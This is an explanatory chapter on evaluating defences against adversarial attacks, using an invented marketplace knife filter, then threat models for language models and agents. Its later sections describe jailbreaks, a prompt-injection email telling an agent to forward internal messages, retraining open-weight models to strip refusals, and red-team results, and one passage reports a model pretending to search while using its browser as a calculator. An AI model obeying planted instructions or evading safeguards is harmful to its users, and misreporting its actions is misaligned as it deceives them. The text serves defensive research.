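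The worm and the spying campaign both attacked ordinary computer systems. For attacks on classifiers, the closest measurement is *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can do the work of a specialist who breaks published defences. Agents received the paper and code for each of 75 defences against small perturbations, and had to produce altered images that would defeat it. Simplified code from a self-study course made up 24 of the defences, and the other 51 were real research code. The best agent on the research code broke 21% of those defences. Another agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research code, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on research code.

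Those results are from early 2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that a defender should expect a much higher figure now. The agents also had perfect knowledge of each defence, which a knife seller wouldn't have. Still, a defender can no longer assume that computing an attack on a known model requires an expensive expert.

The safest assumption for the marketplace is that labour will soon cost nothing. Then a seller with three attempts makes $0.70 per account, and a seller with two attempts loses $1.10. The two-attempt limit therefore works even if labour is free, but it depends on the price of an account, which an agent can reduce only by finding a cheaper way through the account check. The staff should watch that price more closely than the price of AI.

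### Attackers who don't need a profit

All these calculations assume that the attacker wants money. A government that wants to change an election result, or an activist who wants to embarrass a company, may spend far more than the attack could earn. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as long campaigns against a chosen victim. Herley also accepts that defending against every attack can be appropriate where a system needs very high assurance.

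A cost estimate can still help predict which method such an attacker would choose, because even a state has a limited number of skilled people and will usually prefer an easy route to a difficult one. The estimate does not show whether the attack will happen, so the defender also has to ask who would want the result and what they have done elsewhere.

Averages also work badly for rare disasters. Suppose the marketplace's staff estimate a 1% chance each year that someone will steal all the identity documents it holds, at a cost of 50 million dollars. The expected loss is 500,000 dollars a year, compared with about 342,000 from the banned listings in the example above, so the theft would deserve more attention even though it probably won't happen in any given decade. But if the true chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only 50,000 dollars a year, and the order is reversed. The staff can't determine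 which figure is right from a few years of logs that show no theft.

A company that couldn't survive the theft shouldn't rely on the average in either case, because it would close before it could benefit from the years without a theft. It would do better to decide on the largest loss it could bear and defend separately against anything that might exceed it. For the documents, the cheapest defence may be to delete them after the account check.

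### When a robust model is worth its cost

A model trained to resist attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, published in 2025, compare the two kinds of error. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. In their equation, every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

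> p × A = z.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The equation also gives the break-even share of inputs that come from attackers, above which the robust model is the better choice. For a robust model that is five percentage points less accurate, this share is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%.

Errors rarely cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that a lender may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has already moved abroad. If an error on an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give a break-even share of

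> p = z / (z + r × (A − z)).

With r = 100, the share falls from 5.3% to about 0.06%, or one input in 1,800. The decision therefore depends heavily on r, which a defender has to estimate from the damage real attacks do.

The assumptions favour the robust model. Even the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench makes far more mistakes under attack than on ordinary photographs, so a real robust model prevents less damage than assumed. The calculation also leaves out the extra cost of training, which raises the break-even share further. p should include only attacks that the robust model would stop, so for a filter that resists small changes to pixels, it should exclude attacks such as hiding a knife under a towel.

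For the marketplace, suppose that ten photographs a day contain small computed changes, that all ten fool the present filter, and that a robust filter would stop them all. If each would have caused 200 dollars of damage, the robust filter prevents 2,000 dollars of damage a day. If each false flag costs one dollar to review, the filter breaks even at 2,000 additional false flags a day, or 0.2% of all uploads. If it wrongly flagged another 1% of uploads, the reviews would cost 10,000 dollars a day, five times the damage prevented.

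Raff and colleagues advise most companies to change the system around the model instead of building a robust model. A company can require a credit card before anyone may use the model, add simple rules that are hard to get around, or retrain regularly so that an attack soon stops working. It can also check a random sample of inputs to estimate an upper limit on p. If reviewers check 3,000 random uploads and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of uploads. That sample is too small for the marketplace, which would need about 300,000 checks to rule out ten attacks per million uploads with the same confidence.

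Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight published cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and suggested a remedy for each.

| Case | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Antivirus product that home users could take apart | Robust model |
| Face-recognition service that exposed its data and code | Better data storage and less detailed answers, plus a robust model |
| Tax office deceived by generated faces | Fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person |
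| Sticker on a hat that confuses face recognition | Cropping the image, or a person who checks it |
| Voice check deceived by added sound | Accept only registered devices |
| Translation model copied through queries | None needed |
| Spam filter evaded with a substitute model | None needed, because other parts of the system still worked |
| Search engine accused of copying a rival's results | None needed |

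A robust model was part of the remedy in only two of the eight cases. In three, the researchers preferred measures outside machine learning, and in the other three they saw no need for a new defence. These cases are weak evidence about attacks in general because the sample is small, it leaves out attacks done entirely by hand, and nobody tested whether the suggested measures would have worked.

In both exceptions, an outsider could obtain detailed knowledge of the model, either by taking apart a product or by finding files that a company had left exposed. Raff and colleagues rate evasion with perfect knowledge as impractical against an average company, because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. But their cases suggest that a company that gives its model to customers shouldn't rely on that rating.

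They recommend considering robust models for banks and other targets where a successful attack pays very well, for governments, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also expect the balance to change as companies improve their ordinary security. An attack on the model may eventually become the easiest one left, so even a company that doesn't need a robust model now should include one in its long-term plans.

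The marketplace is none of these, but its phone app may contain a copy of the filter. If so, the staff should move the filter to the server before they switch to a robust one. That would remove the seller's easiest way to get the parameters without adding any false flags.

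## Choosing test data that matches deployment

If the staff of the invented marketplace ever consider a robust filter, they will have to test it and their present filter on the same photographs, and the choice of photographs may determine which performs better. The main text of Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 critique treats ordinary test error as the baseline because of the test set attack. Goodfellow, one of the coauthors, argues in his own subsection that the ordinary test set is also unrealistic, because it usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains no attackers.

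Goodfellow also cared more about how easily an attacker can exploit a model's errors than about how many errors it makes. His example was the one-step gradient attack, which turns each image into a single altered image. These altered images take up no measurable part of the space of possible images, yet most undefended models get them wrong, and anyone who has the model can compute them. He added that it also matters whether the same error works against other models.

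He concluded that designers should approximate the conditions a model will meet. It is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers never appear, and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. His co-authors similarly asked designers to state which inputs they expect and how much each kind of error matters. The two views differ mainly on what to assume when nobody knows how common attacks are.

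### How many attackers justify a defence

Suppose attackers supply a share p of all inputs. An undefended model has clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R. A defended model loses g points of clean accuracy and gains r points of robust accuracy. Their overall accuracies are

> undefended: (1 − p) × C + p × R
>
> defended: (1 − p) × (C − g) + p × (R + r).

The defended model is better when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × g, which means

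> p > g / (g + r).

The right-hand side is the break-even attacker share. The equation from Raff and colleagues is a special case where every attack fools the undefended model and the defended model does equally well on attacks and ordinary inputs.

Goodfellow illustrated the trade-off with a defence he had helped to develop. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a model to give an image and its attacked version similar logits, which are the raw scores a network computes for each label. On ImageNet photographs, with an l∞ budget of 16/255 and targeted attacks, they reported a robust accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy dipped slightly, to 72%. Their plot puts the break-even share at 7.1%. The gain r is 27.2 points, so g must have been about 2.08 points:

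> 2.08 / (2.08 + 27.2) = 7.1%.

The same plot shows that their version of ordinary adversarial training was not the best choice at any attacker share. It raised robust accuracy by only 3.2 points, to 3.9%, so to compete it would have had to lower clean accuracy by less than a quarter of a point.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a longer attack within the same budget and cut the defended model's accuracy to 0.6%. They found that an undefended model was also close to zero. If it was exactly zero, r is 0.6 points and the break-even share becomes

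> 2.08 / (2.08 + 0.6) = 78%.

If the undefended model kept the 0.7% that Kannan and colleagues measured, the defence gained nothing, and no share of inputs from attackers, however large, would justify it. Both calculations take g from the original paper. Engstrom and colleagues tested the models in the official code release. The defence's developers acknowledged the result but said their own figures came from different, unreleased models. Even so, a designer who adopted the defence because attackers supplied 10% of inputs would probably have made the wrong choice.

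### When attackers choose their share

The formula treats p, the share of inputs that attackers supply, as fixed, but attackers send more when their attacks work. Suppose an undefended model has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while a defended one has 93% and 40%. The break-even share is 2 / (2 + 40), or 4.8%. If attackers supply 1% of inputs today, the undefended model seems better, with about 94% overall accuracy against 92.5%. But attackers might raise their share to 10% once they learn that the undefended model is weak, and its overall accuracy would then fall to 85.5%. If they gain less from attacking the defended model and stay at 1%, its accuracy remains 92.5%. The defender therefore needs a separate estimate of p for each model.

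Attackers can also change their method. If a filter resists small pixel changes, sellers may go back to ordinary photographs, where the filter's lower clean accuracy helps them. The marketplace would then incur the loss g without the gain r.

Unequal costs change the answer as well. If an error on an attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share is

> g / (g + c × r).

With c = 100, the original logit-pairing figures give 0.08% and the corrected ones give about 3.4%. Ordinary errors also aren't all equally harmful. Gilmer and colleagues note that a spam filter does more harm by hiding an important email than by letting an advertisement through, so the defender has to know which kind of error makes up the g points.

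### Base rates

The marketplace's filter looks excellent or poor depending on the proportion of banned photographs in its test set. Its recall, the share of banned photographs that it flags, is 95%. Its precision is the share of flagged photographs that show banned goods. The filter flags 10,940 photographs a day, 950 of them correctly, so its precision is 8.7%. On a test set with 1,000 banned and 1,000 permitted photographs, it would make 950 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%.

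If b is the base rate, t the recall and f the share of permitted photographs that the filter wrongly flags, then

> precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

| Base rate of banned goods | Precision with t = 95% and f = 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |

Accuracy is even less informative. The filter labels 99.0% of all uploads correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

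Whether 8.7% is good enough depends on what the site does with flagged photographs. Reviewers look at about 12 of them for each banned item they find, and that may be worth the wages. If the site automatically closed accounts after one flag, 91% of those closures would be wrong. For half its flags to be right at the same recall, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand permitted photographs.

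A balanced test set is still useful because a random sample of 10,000 uploads would contain only about ten banned photographs, far too few to measure recall. The staff should collect many banned and many permitted photographs, measure recall and false flags separately, and then put the real base rate into the formula.

Many recent evaluations don't give readers enough information to estimate how a defence would perform in deployment. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published systems that protect AI agents from malicious instructions, and finds a usable false-positive rate for only three. One of the six includes a detector with 96.01% accuracy on a balanced test set. If that detector erred equally often on malicious and harmless messages, and one message in a thousand were malicious, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.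 *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys defences for AI systems that look up documents before answering, and finds 12 with no reported false-positive rate at the threshold they would use in practice.

### Splitting data by time

Researchers often shuffle their data, divide it into ten parts, and test on each part in turn after training on the other nine. If the data covers several years, the model trains on some inputs that are newer than those it is tested on, which can't happen in deployment. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

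| Arrangement of the data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The same years, but 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split usually puts a relative of each test program in the training set. A deployed detector has to handle new families. Test results are also misleading when the malware and the benign apps come from different periods, because the detector can learn to recognise an app's age, for instance from the system functions that were available when its author wrote it.

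The last row shows that putting the data in time order isn't enough. With 90% malware, both detectors appear to have hardly aged, but a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test set and only 0.18 on one with 10% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these findings into three rules. All training data must be older than all test data, both classes must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. The training set may contain a different share, since a larger one raises recall but lowers precision. They also proposed averaging a model's monthly scores over the test period to summarize how well it performs as it ages. MaMaDroid had the best published score, but a third detector, based on deep learning, had the best average over the two years, at 0.64. DREBIN beat the deep-learning detector only in the first few months.

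Even the realistic scores may be slightly too high. Estimates of the share of malicious Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, so the researchers' choice of 10% was a judgement. They also left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the source collection. These are presumably the hard cases, which a deployed detector would still have to classify. Three of the same researchers later co-wrote a guide advising against removing uncertain examples from test data.

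Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. The marketplace retrains its filter every month, so the staff should follow the same schedule in testing by training on everything up to the end of May, testing on June, then adding June to the training data and testing on July. They should also keep all of one seller's photographs on the same side of the split, because ten pictures of one knife are as closely related as samples from one malware family. They should wait before using the newest month, because a missed knife counts as a permitted photograph until a buyer reports it, and a test set from last week would therefore make the filter look better than it is.

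### Where each class comes from

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, meaning data that doesn't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of them. In 73%, the model used information it wouldn't have in practice, for example because the researchers had chosen features using the test set. The 30 papers weren't a random sample, but the reviewers gave them the benefit of the doubt, so the counts may be too low. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends its list of mistakes to anyone designing an experiment.

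An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how easily sampling bias arises. A researcher who needs harmless Android apps will mostly find them in Google's store, while most malware in the usual collection comes from Chinese stores. They trained the DREBIN detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with malware from Google's store. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the detector missed more than four times as many malicious apps, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, which suggests that the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

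The marketplace could make the same mistake by collecting pictures of banned knives from police websites and pictures of permitted goods from its own sellers. A filter might then learn to recognise evidence labels and grey backgrounds instead of knives.

A simple method can expose an unrealistic test set. Arp and colleagues took recorded network traffic from an experiment with a simulated attack and compared a complex neural detector with a rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window. With one false alarm per thousand harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and the neural detector caught 88.2%. The rule would be unlikely to do so well on a real network. It did well here because the recorded attack was conspicuous and all normal traffic seemed to stop when it began. A team testing an image classifier could try sorting its test photographs by file size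 or average brightness, and would need different photographs if that separated the classes.

### Shifted data and unfamiliar disguises

A shifted test set contains inputs from a place, time or group that the training data didn't cover. WILDS, a public collection of such datasets, includes tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training images and wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. Nobody designed these changes to fool a model. They can represent what happens when the marketplace opens in another country or a popular phone starts processing pictures differently, but not a seller who keeps trying until something gets through. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that a filter will resist attacks. A bad score is more useful, because a filter that fails on accidental changes will probably also fail on deliberate ones.

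Some collections come closer to real attacks. *EMBER2024* (2025) contains over 3.2 million harmless and malicious files and has a separate challenge set of evasive malware. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the challenge set consists of 6,315 malicious files that at first evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many such products. The detector released with the collection catches 94.48% of the ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, but far less of the challenge set. The challenge files are evidence of what gets past defences in practice, but they include only malware that somebody eventually noticed.

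The marketplace could build its own challenge set from photographs of knives that buyers reported after the filter had passed them. This set would be useful for finding weaknesses but unfair for comparing filters. The current filter missed every photograph in it, so almost any replacement would look like an improvement.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest preparing for new disguises by listing families of changes that preserve an image's content and leaving at least one family out of training. The staff might list covered goods, odd angles, bad light, cluttered backgrounds and edited files, train on four of these and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each one. Suppose the filter catches 80 of 100 covered knives if it trained on covered goods, and 55 if it didn't. The 55 is the better guide to how well it will handle new disguises.

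The result on held-out families may still be too optimistic. The staff thought of all five families, and a seller may think of something quite different. Similarly, attacks beat the Android detectors of McFadden and colleagues by using pieces of code left out of training. Gilmer and colleagues still consider held-out families a more reliable measure than performance under the worst small perturbation, because researchers have so often had to correct their estimates of that performance.

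### Testing on live traffic

Real inputs from deployment are the test data that match it most closely. A shadow test runs the new model on these inputs and records its decisions without acting on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends shadow tests for programs that control computer networks, and advises continuing them until the results are stable under varied conditions.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a small example, a monitor for an AI agent that had raised no false alarms in offline tests with only four harmless cases. On its first day of real data, a rule against repetitive text flagged the star ratings shared by about ten sources, and the alarm would have recurred daily. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. Those 26 days are good evidence about false alarms but almost none about misses,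 since nobody knows whether any real problems occurred.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a much larger shadow test at Anthropic. Their filter is designed to flag conversations in which someone seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over the month from 1 December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries to the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Wrongly flagged queries are part of that total, so the filter would wrongly refuse at most 0.05% of traffic.

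They compare this with 0.38% for the first version of the system. That figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it is based on only about 19 additional refusals. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because in their own comparison a version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real queries, and two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

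The same comparison shows why public data is a poor substitute for a system's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had set the older filter design and its first replacement to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. On real traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the replacement 0.038%, a difference of almost a factor of two.

Another method is to replay old traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, counting how often the model misbehaved in each of 20 ways. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the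 time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was available for only some kinds. For those, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

Difficult old cases were therefore a poor guide to how often a new model would fail, which is another reason not to judge the marketplace's filters by past misses. But overall, the replay did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same. In its worst error, it predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of 100,000 cases, when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that behaved differently. They also suggest replaying the most recent traffic, because rates often changed more during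 one model's use than between one model and the next.

Replaying old traffic can still miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Replaying more traffic also doesn't show how attackers would adapt to a new filter. Old traffic contains attacks designed against the old system, and attackers can't react to a filter that runs only in a shadow test. When the marketplace replays last month's uploads, they include the picture of a knife under a towel because the current filter rejected the first picture. A new filter might have provoked a different second attempt.

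### Three test sets, reported apart

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind filter built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their approach is a useful model. They measured false alarms on four test sets, including long samples of random traffic and harmless requests that resemble attacks. They measured misses on five more, including long attacks, known tricks for getting round safeguards, and new attacks from an automated attacker. Four of the nine sets contained a kind of input that was absent from the filter's training data. They chose the filter's threshold on different data before combining the errors into one weighted score, with the most weight on false alarms for harmless requests.

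Reporting the results separately matters because the weighted score alone doesn't show where the filter improved. Kramár and colleagues made it much better at handling long inputs, but they report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to it.

For the marketplace, the procedure could be:

1. **Build the ordinary set** from the latest month with settled labels. Take permitted photographs at random. Find banned ones in ways that don't depend on the present filter, such as checking every upload from accounts that the site closed for other reasons. If the staff used only photographs that the filter had flagged, its recall would be 100%.
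2. **Build the shifted set** from new countries, new phones and new kinds of goods, with permitted photographs as well as banned ones.
3. **Build the attacked set** from disguised goods that testers photograph under the limits in the threat model, working against each filter separately. Include at least one family of disguises that neither filter has trained on.
4. **Set each filter's threshold on other data**, and don't change it after looking at the test results.
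5. **Report misses and false flags for each set**, along with the number of photographs behind each figure.
6. **Weight the results last**, using several plausible mixtures of inputs.

Suppose the staff compare their present filter with the one they trained on pasted towels, and get these invented results:

| Test set | Error | Present filter | Pasted-towel filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, permitted | Wrongly flagged | 1% | 1% |
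| Ordinary, banned | Missed | 2% | 3% |
| Shifted, permitted: listings for towels | Wrongly flagged | 1% | 6% |
| Shifted, banned: new phones and countries | Missed | 24% | 26% |
| Attacked, banned | Missed | 40% | 22% |

If the 1,000 banned photographs a day consist of 900 ordinary, 50 shifted and 50 disguised ones, the present filter misses 18 + 12 + 20 = 50 and the new one misses 27 + 13 + 11 = 51. A single weighted score would make the two filters look interchangeable, although the new one frustrates people who sell towels and the present one misses nearly twice as many disguised knives.

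If the number of shifted photographs stays the same, the new filter becomes the better one at about 55 disguised photographs a day. The staff's estimate of 50 is too rough to show which filter is better, and sellers will send more disguised photographs if disguises keep working. The difference between 2% and 3% on ordinary goods could also be due to chance. With only 100 banned photographs, it would amount to one photograph, and the staff would need roughly 2,000 to be reasonably sure it was real. They could first try to reduce the false flags on towels, then run the new filter in a shadow test and have reviewers examine the photographs on which the two filters disagree.

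## Threat models for language models and agents

The small-perturbation setting keeps changes to an image small so that its original label still applies. Large language models, which write text in reply to text, don't fit this arrangement. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to give help its developer forbids, and that help is unacceptable whatever the input looked like. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, describe the attacker's task roughly as follows. Let r be the forbidden request, M(x) the model's reply to a text x, and J a judge that returns 1 if the reply fulfils the request:

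> find any text x such that J(M(x), r) = 1.

The formula has no starting input, no change d and no budget ε. Requiring an input to stay close to an earlier text would not limit the harm, because a strange new input that works does as much harm as a familiar one.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that this difference makes security problems with language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which is still unsolved.

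A classifier has one task, so its errors are easy to recognise. A language model's errors are harder to recognise because people disagree about which replies are harmful, and non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear which inputs count as attacks. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful text back but learns nothing new.

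Attacks are harder to search for on language models than on image classifiers. Someone attacking an image classifier can follow its gradient, but text consists of separate words and no formula measures harm, so automated search works poorly. The strongest attacks often come from human experts, and a defender can't produce those in bulk for training. For some image models, researchers can prove that no change below a small size alters the label. They have no comparable proof for language models when the harm has no formal definition and the attacker can change the input without limit.

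Evaluators often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through harmful replies that the judge misses. Boreiko and colleagues add that a perfect judge would already solve the problem, presumably because a developer could use it to block every harmful reply. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

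Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their argument. One is that the field looks worse only because it has moved from studying a toy problem to studying real attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues wanted in 2018. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image errors, because there are some answers a model never has to give, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard even to test whether a model will never reveal it.

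The other two objections, that newer models are harder to attack and that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough, matter more to someone running a product. Rando and colleagues accept that average results may have improved, but they see little improvement in the worst case, and they warn that complicated systems whose details are kept secret are hard for outsiders to test. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust a developer's estimate of the remaining risk, but it doesn't show that the safeguards fail. A marketplace that loses money on one fraud in a thousand may reasonably settle for making fraud rare.

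### Three attackers in different positions

An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as sending an email or buying something. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The victim is the agent's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. An attacker may also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and retrain it.

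| | User seeking forbidden help | Third party who plants instructions | Person who retrains an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get an answer that the developer forbids | Make an agent act against its user | Remove refusals or restore dangerous knowledge |
| Access | Types any text and sees the reply | Writes a page, email or document, and may never see the result | Has the parameters and can change them |
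| Attempts | Many, until the company closes the account | One for each agent that reads the text | Unlimited, with nobody watching |
| Main cost | Time and new accounts | Almost nothing per reading | Computing power, training examples and skill |
| Matters for | A public assistant with expert knowledge of biology | An agent that reads private email and can send messages | A company about to publish a capable model |
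| Doesn't matter for | An invoice reader that takes no requests from outsiders | A chatbot without tools that reads only what its user types | A model that runs only on its developer's servers |

A user with bad intentions may not need a jailbreak. In a report on late 2025, Google described government-backed groups from four countries using language models to do technical research, choose targets and write phishing messages. Google had not yet seen these groups gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Much of this work resembles ordinary office work, so a test with only plainly forbidden requests would miss it.

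Planting instructions takes an attacker little effort per victim because one text can reach many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models gives the example of an email that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

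An attacker who can retrain a model has the most power. For an image classifier, allowing retraining would make the problem trivial, since the attacker could teach it wrong labels. An attacker who retrains a language model to extract information doesn't mind damaging its other abilities. Rando and colleagues explain that a defence against retraining is also hard to test. The tester has to search over the model's parameters, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an input, and choose many training settings. An attack may therefore fail only because the tester chose poor settings.

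A developer can't stop misuse by suspending accounts once a model's parameters are public. The main protection left is for the model to lack dangerous knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates arguments that a model is unable to do serious harm from arguments that safeguards will prevent that harm. It also warns that someone who steals the parameters may bypass many safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers therefore has to secure the parameters before it can exclude retraining by attackers from its threat model.

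### Limiting attacks by how probable their text is

Boreiko and colleagues propose to replace distance from an original with a property of the text itself, namely how likely it is to occur in ordinary writing. They split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and counted how often each token follows each other token. The collection contained about a trillion tokens. Apart from a small correction for pairs that never occur,

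> p(next token) = count of the pair / count of the first token.

They then slide a window of eight tokens along the attacker's text. Each window contains seven neighbouring pairs, and its perplexity is

> (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7).

Higher perplexity means stranger text. An attack counts only if every window has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary prompts meet. The limit is loose enough to allow some very unlikely pairs. If six of a window's seven pairs each have a probability of one in 100 and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is only 1,000. With two one-in-a-billion pairs it is 10,000, and with three it is 100,000, which exceeds the limit.

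When the researchers adapted five published attacks to this rule, the strongest succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten open-weight models, compared with 89% without the rule. The rule therefore adds little as a defence, but it is more useful for comparing attacks, because it applies equally to every model and anyone can see which pairs of words made a text improbable. The researchers also report the total computation behind each attack, so readers can see which attacks need little computing and which need a great deal.

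The limit doesn't capture most of what makes a human attacker dangerous, since a person who writes a persuasive request uses probable words without trying. The comparison covers only automated, single-turn attacks, while Rando and colleagues point out that human experts often do best and that some attacks take several turns. A service that used the limit as a filter would also wrongly reject about 1,000 of every million ordinary prompts.

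### Limiting attackers by time, money and expertise

Another approach is to set no limit on the text and ask how much work an attacker will do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer might argue this way. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The attacker in this one has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

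The developer proceeds in these steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each tester has fulfilled after each hour spent evading the safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, their recorded time goes up by however long a separate team needed to get a new account.
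4. An "uplift model" combines the delay with an estimate of how long novices would persist, and converts the result into risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 novices a year attempt some serious harm, and that each one who persists long enough has a 1% chance of succeeding.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 30 | 2 | 0.02 |
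| Assistant with safeguards | 20 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |

The assistant adds 0.18 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them. The developer compares the 0.03 with a threshold chosen in advance. This comparison is more informative than a jailbreak success rate because it connects the test to a decision about release.

Attackers share what they find, and a universal jailbreak works for almost any question with no further effort. If someone publishes one, the ten weeks of delay disappear for everybody and the added risk returns to 0.18. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and pay for reported jailbreaks, including any on the black market that a novice could afford. The developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, to leave time to respond before the risk crosses the threshold.

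The estimate of how long novices would persist comes largely from expert judgement, and there are few real cases to check it against. The $30,000 limit also excludes professionals and governments, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the assistant does not increase the risk they pose. That argument may be harder to make for a model with expert abilities.

### What developers assumed in late 2026

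Anthropic releases one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. The September system card describes two attackers who want chemical or biological weapons. The first is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a known weapon. The second is a well-resourced team that wants a new weapon but has none of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to help the first attacker significantly, but not as able to replace a leading specialist for the second.

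For cybersecurity, Anthropic rates a jailbreak on four scales: how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how much human effort an attack using it takes, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that takes an expert a week and works once is a much smaller threat than one that anybody can copy, though both would count equally in a simple tally of successes. Anthropic reports no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in the most severe category.

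| Tester | Extent of the test | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
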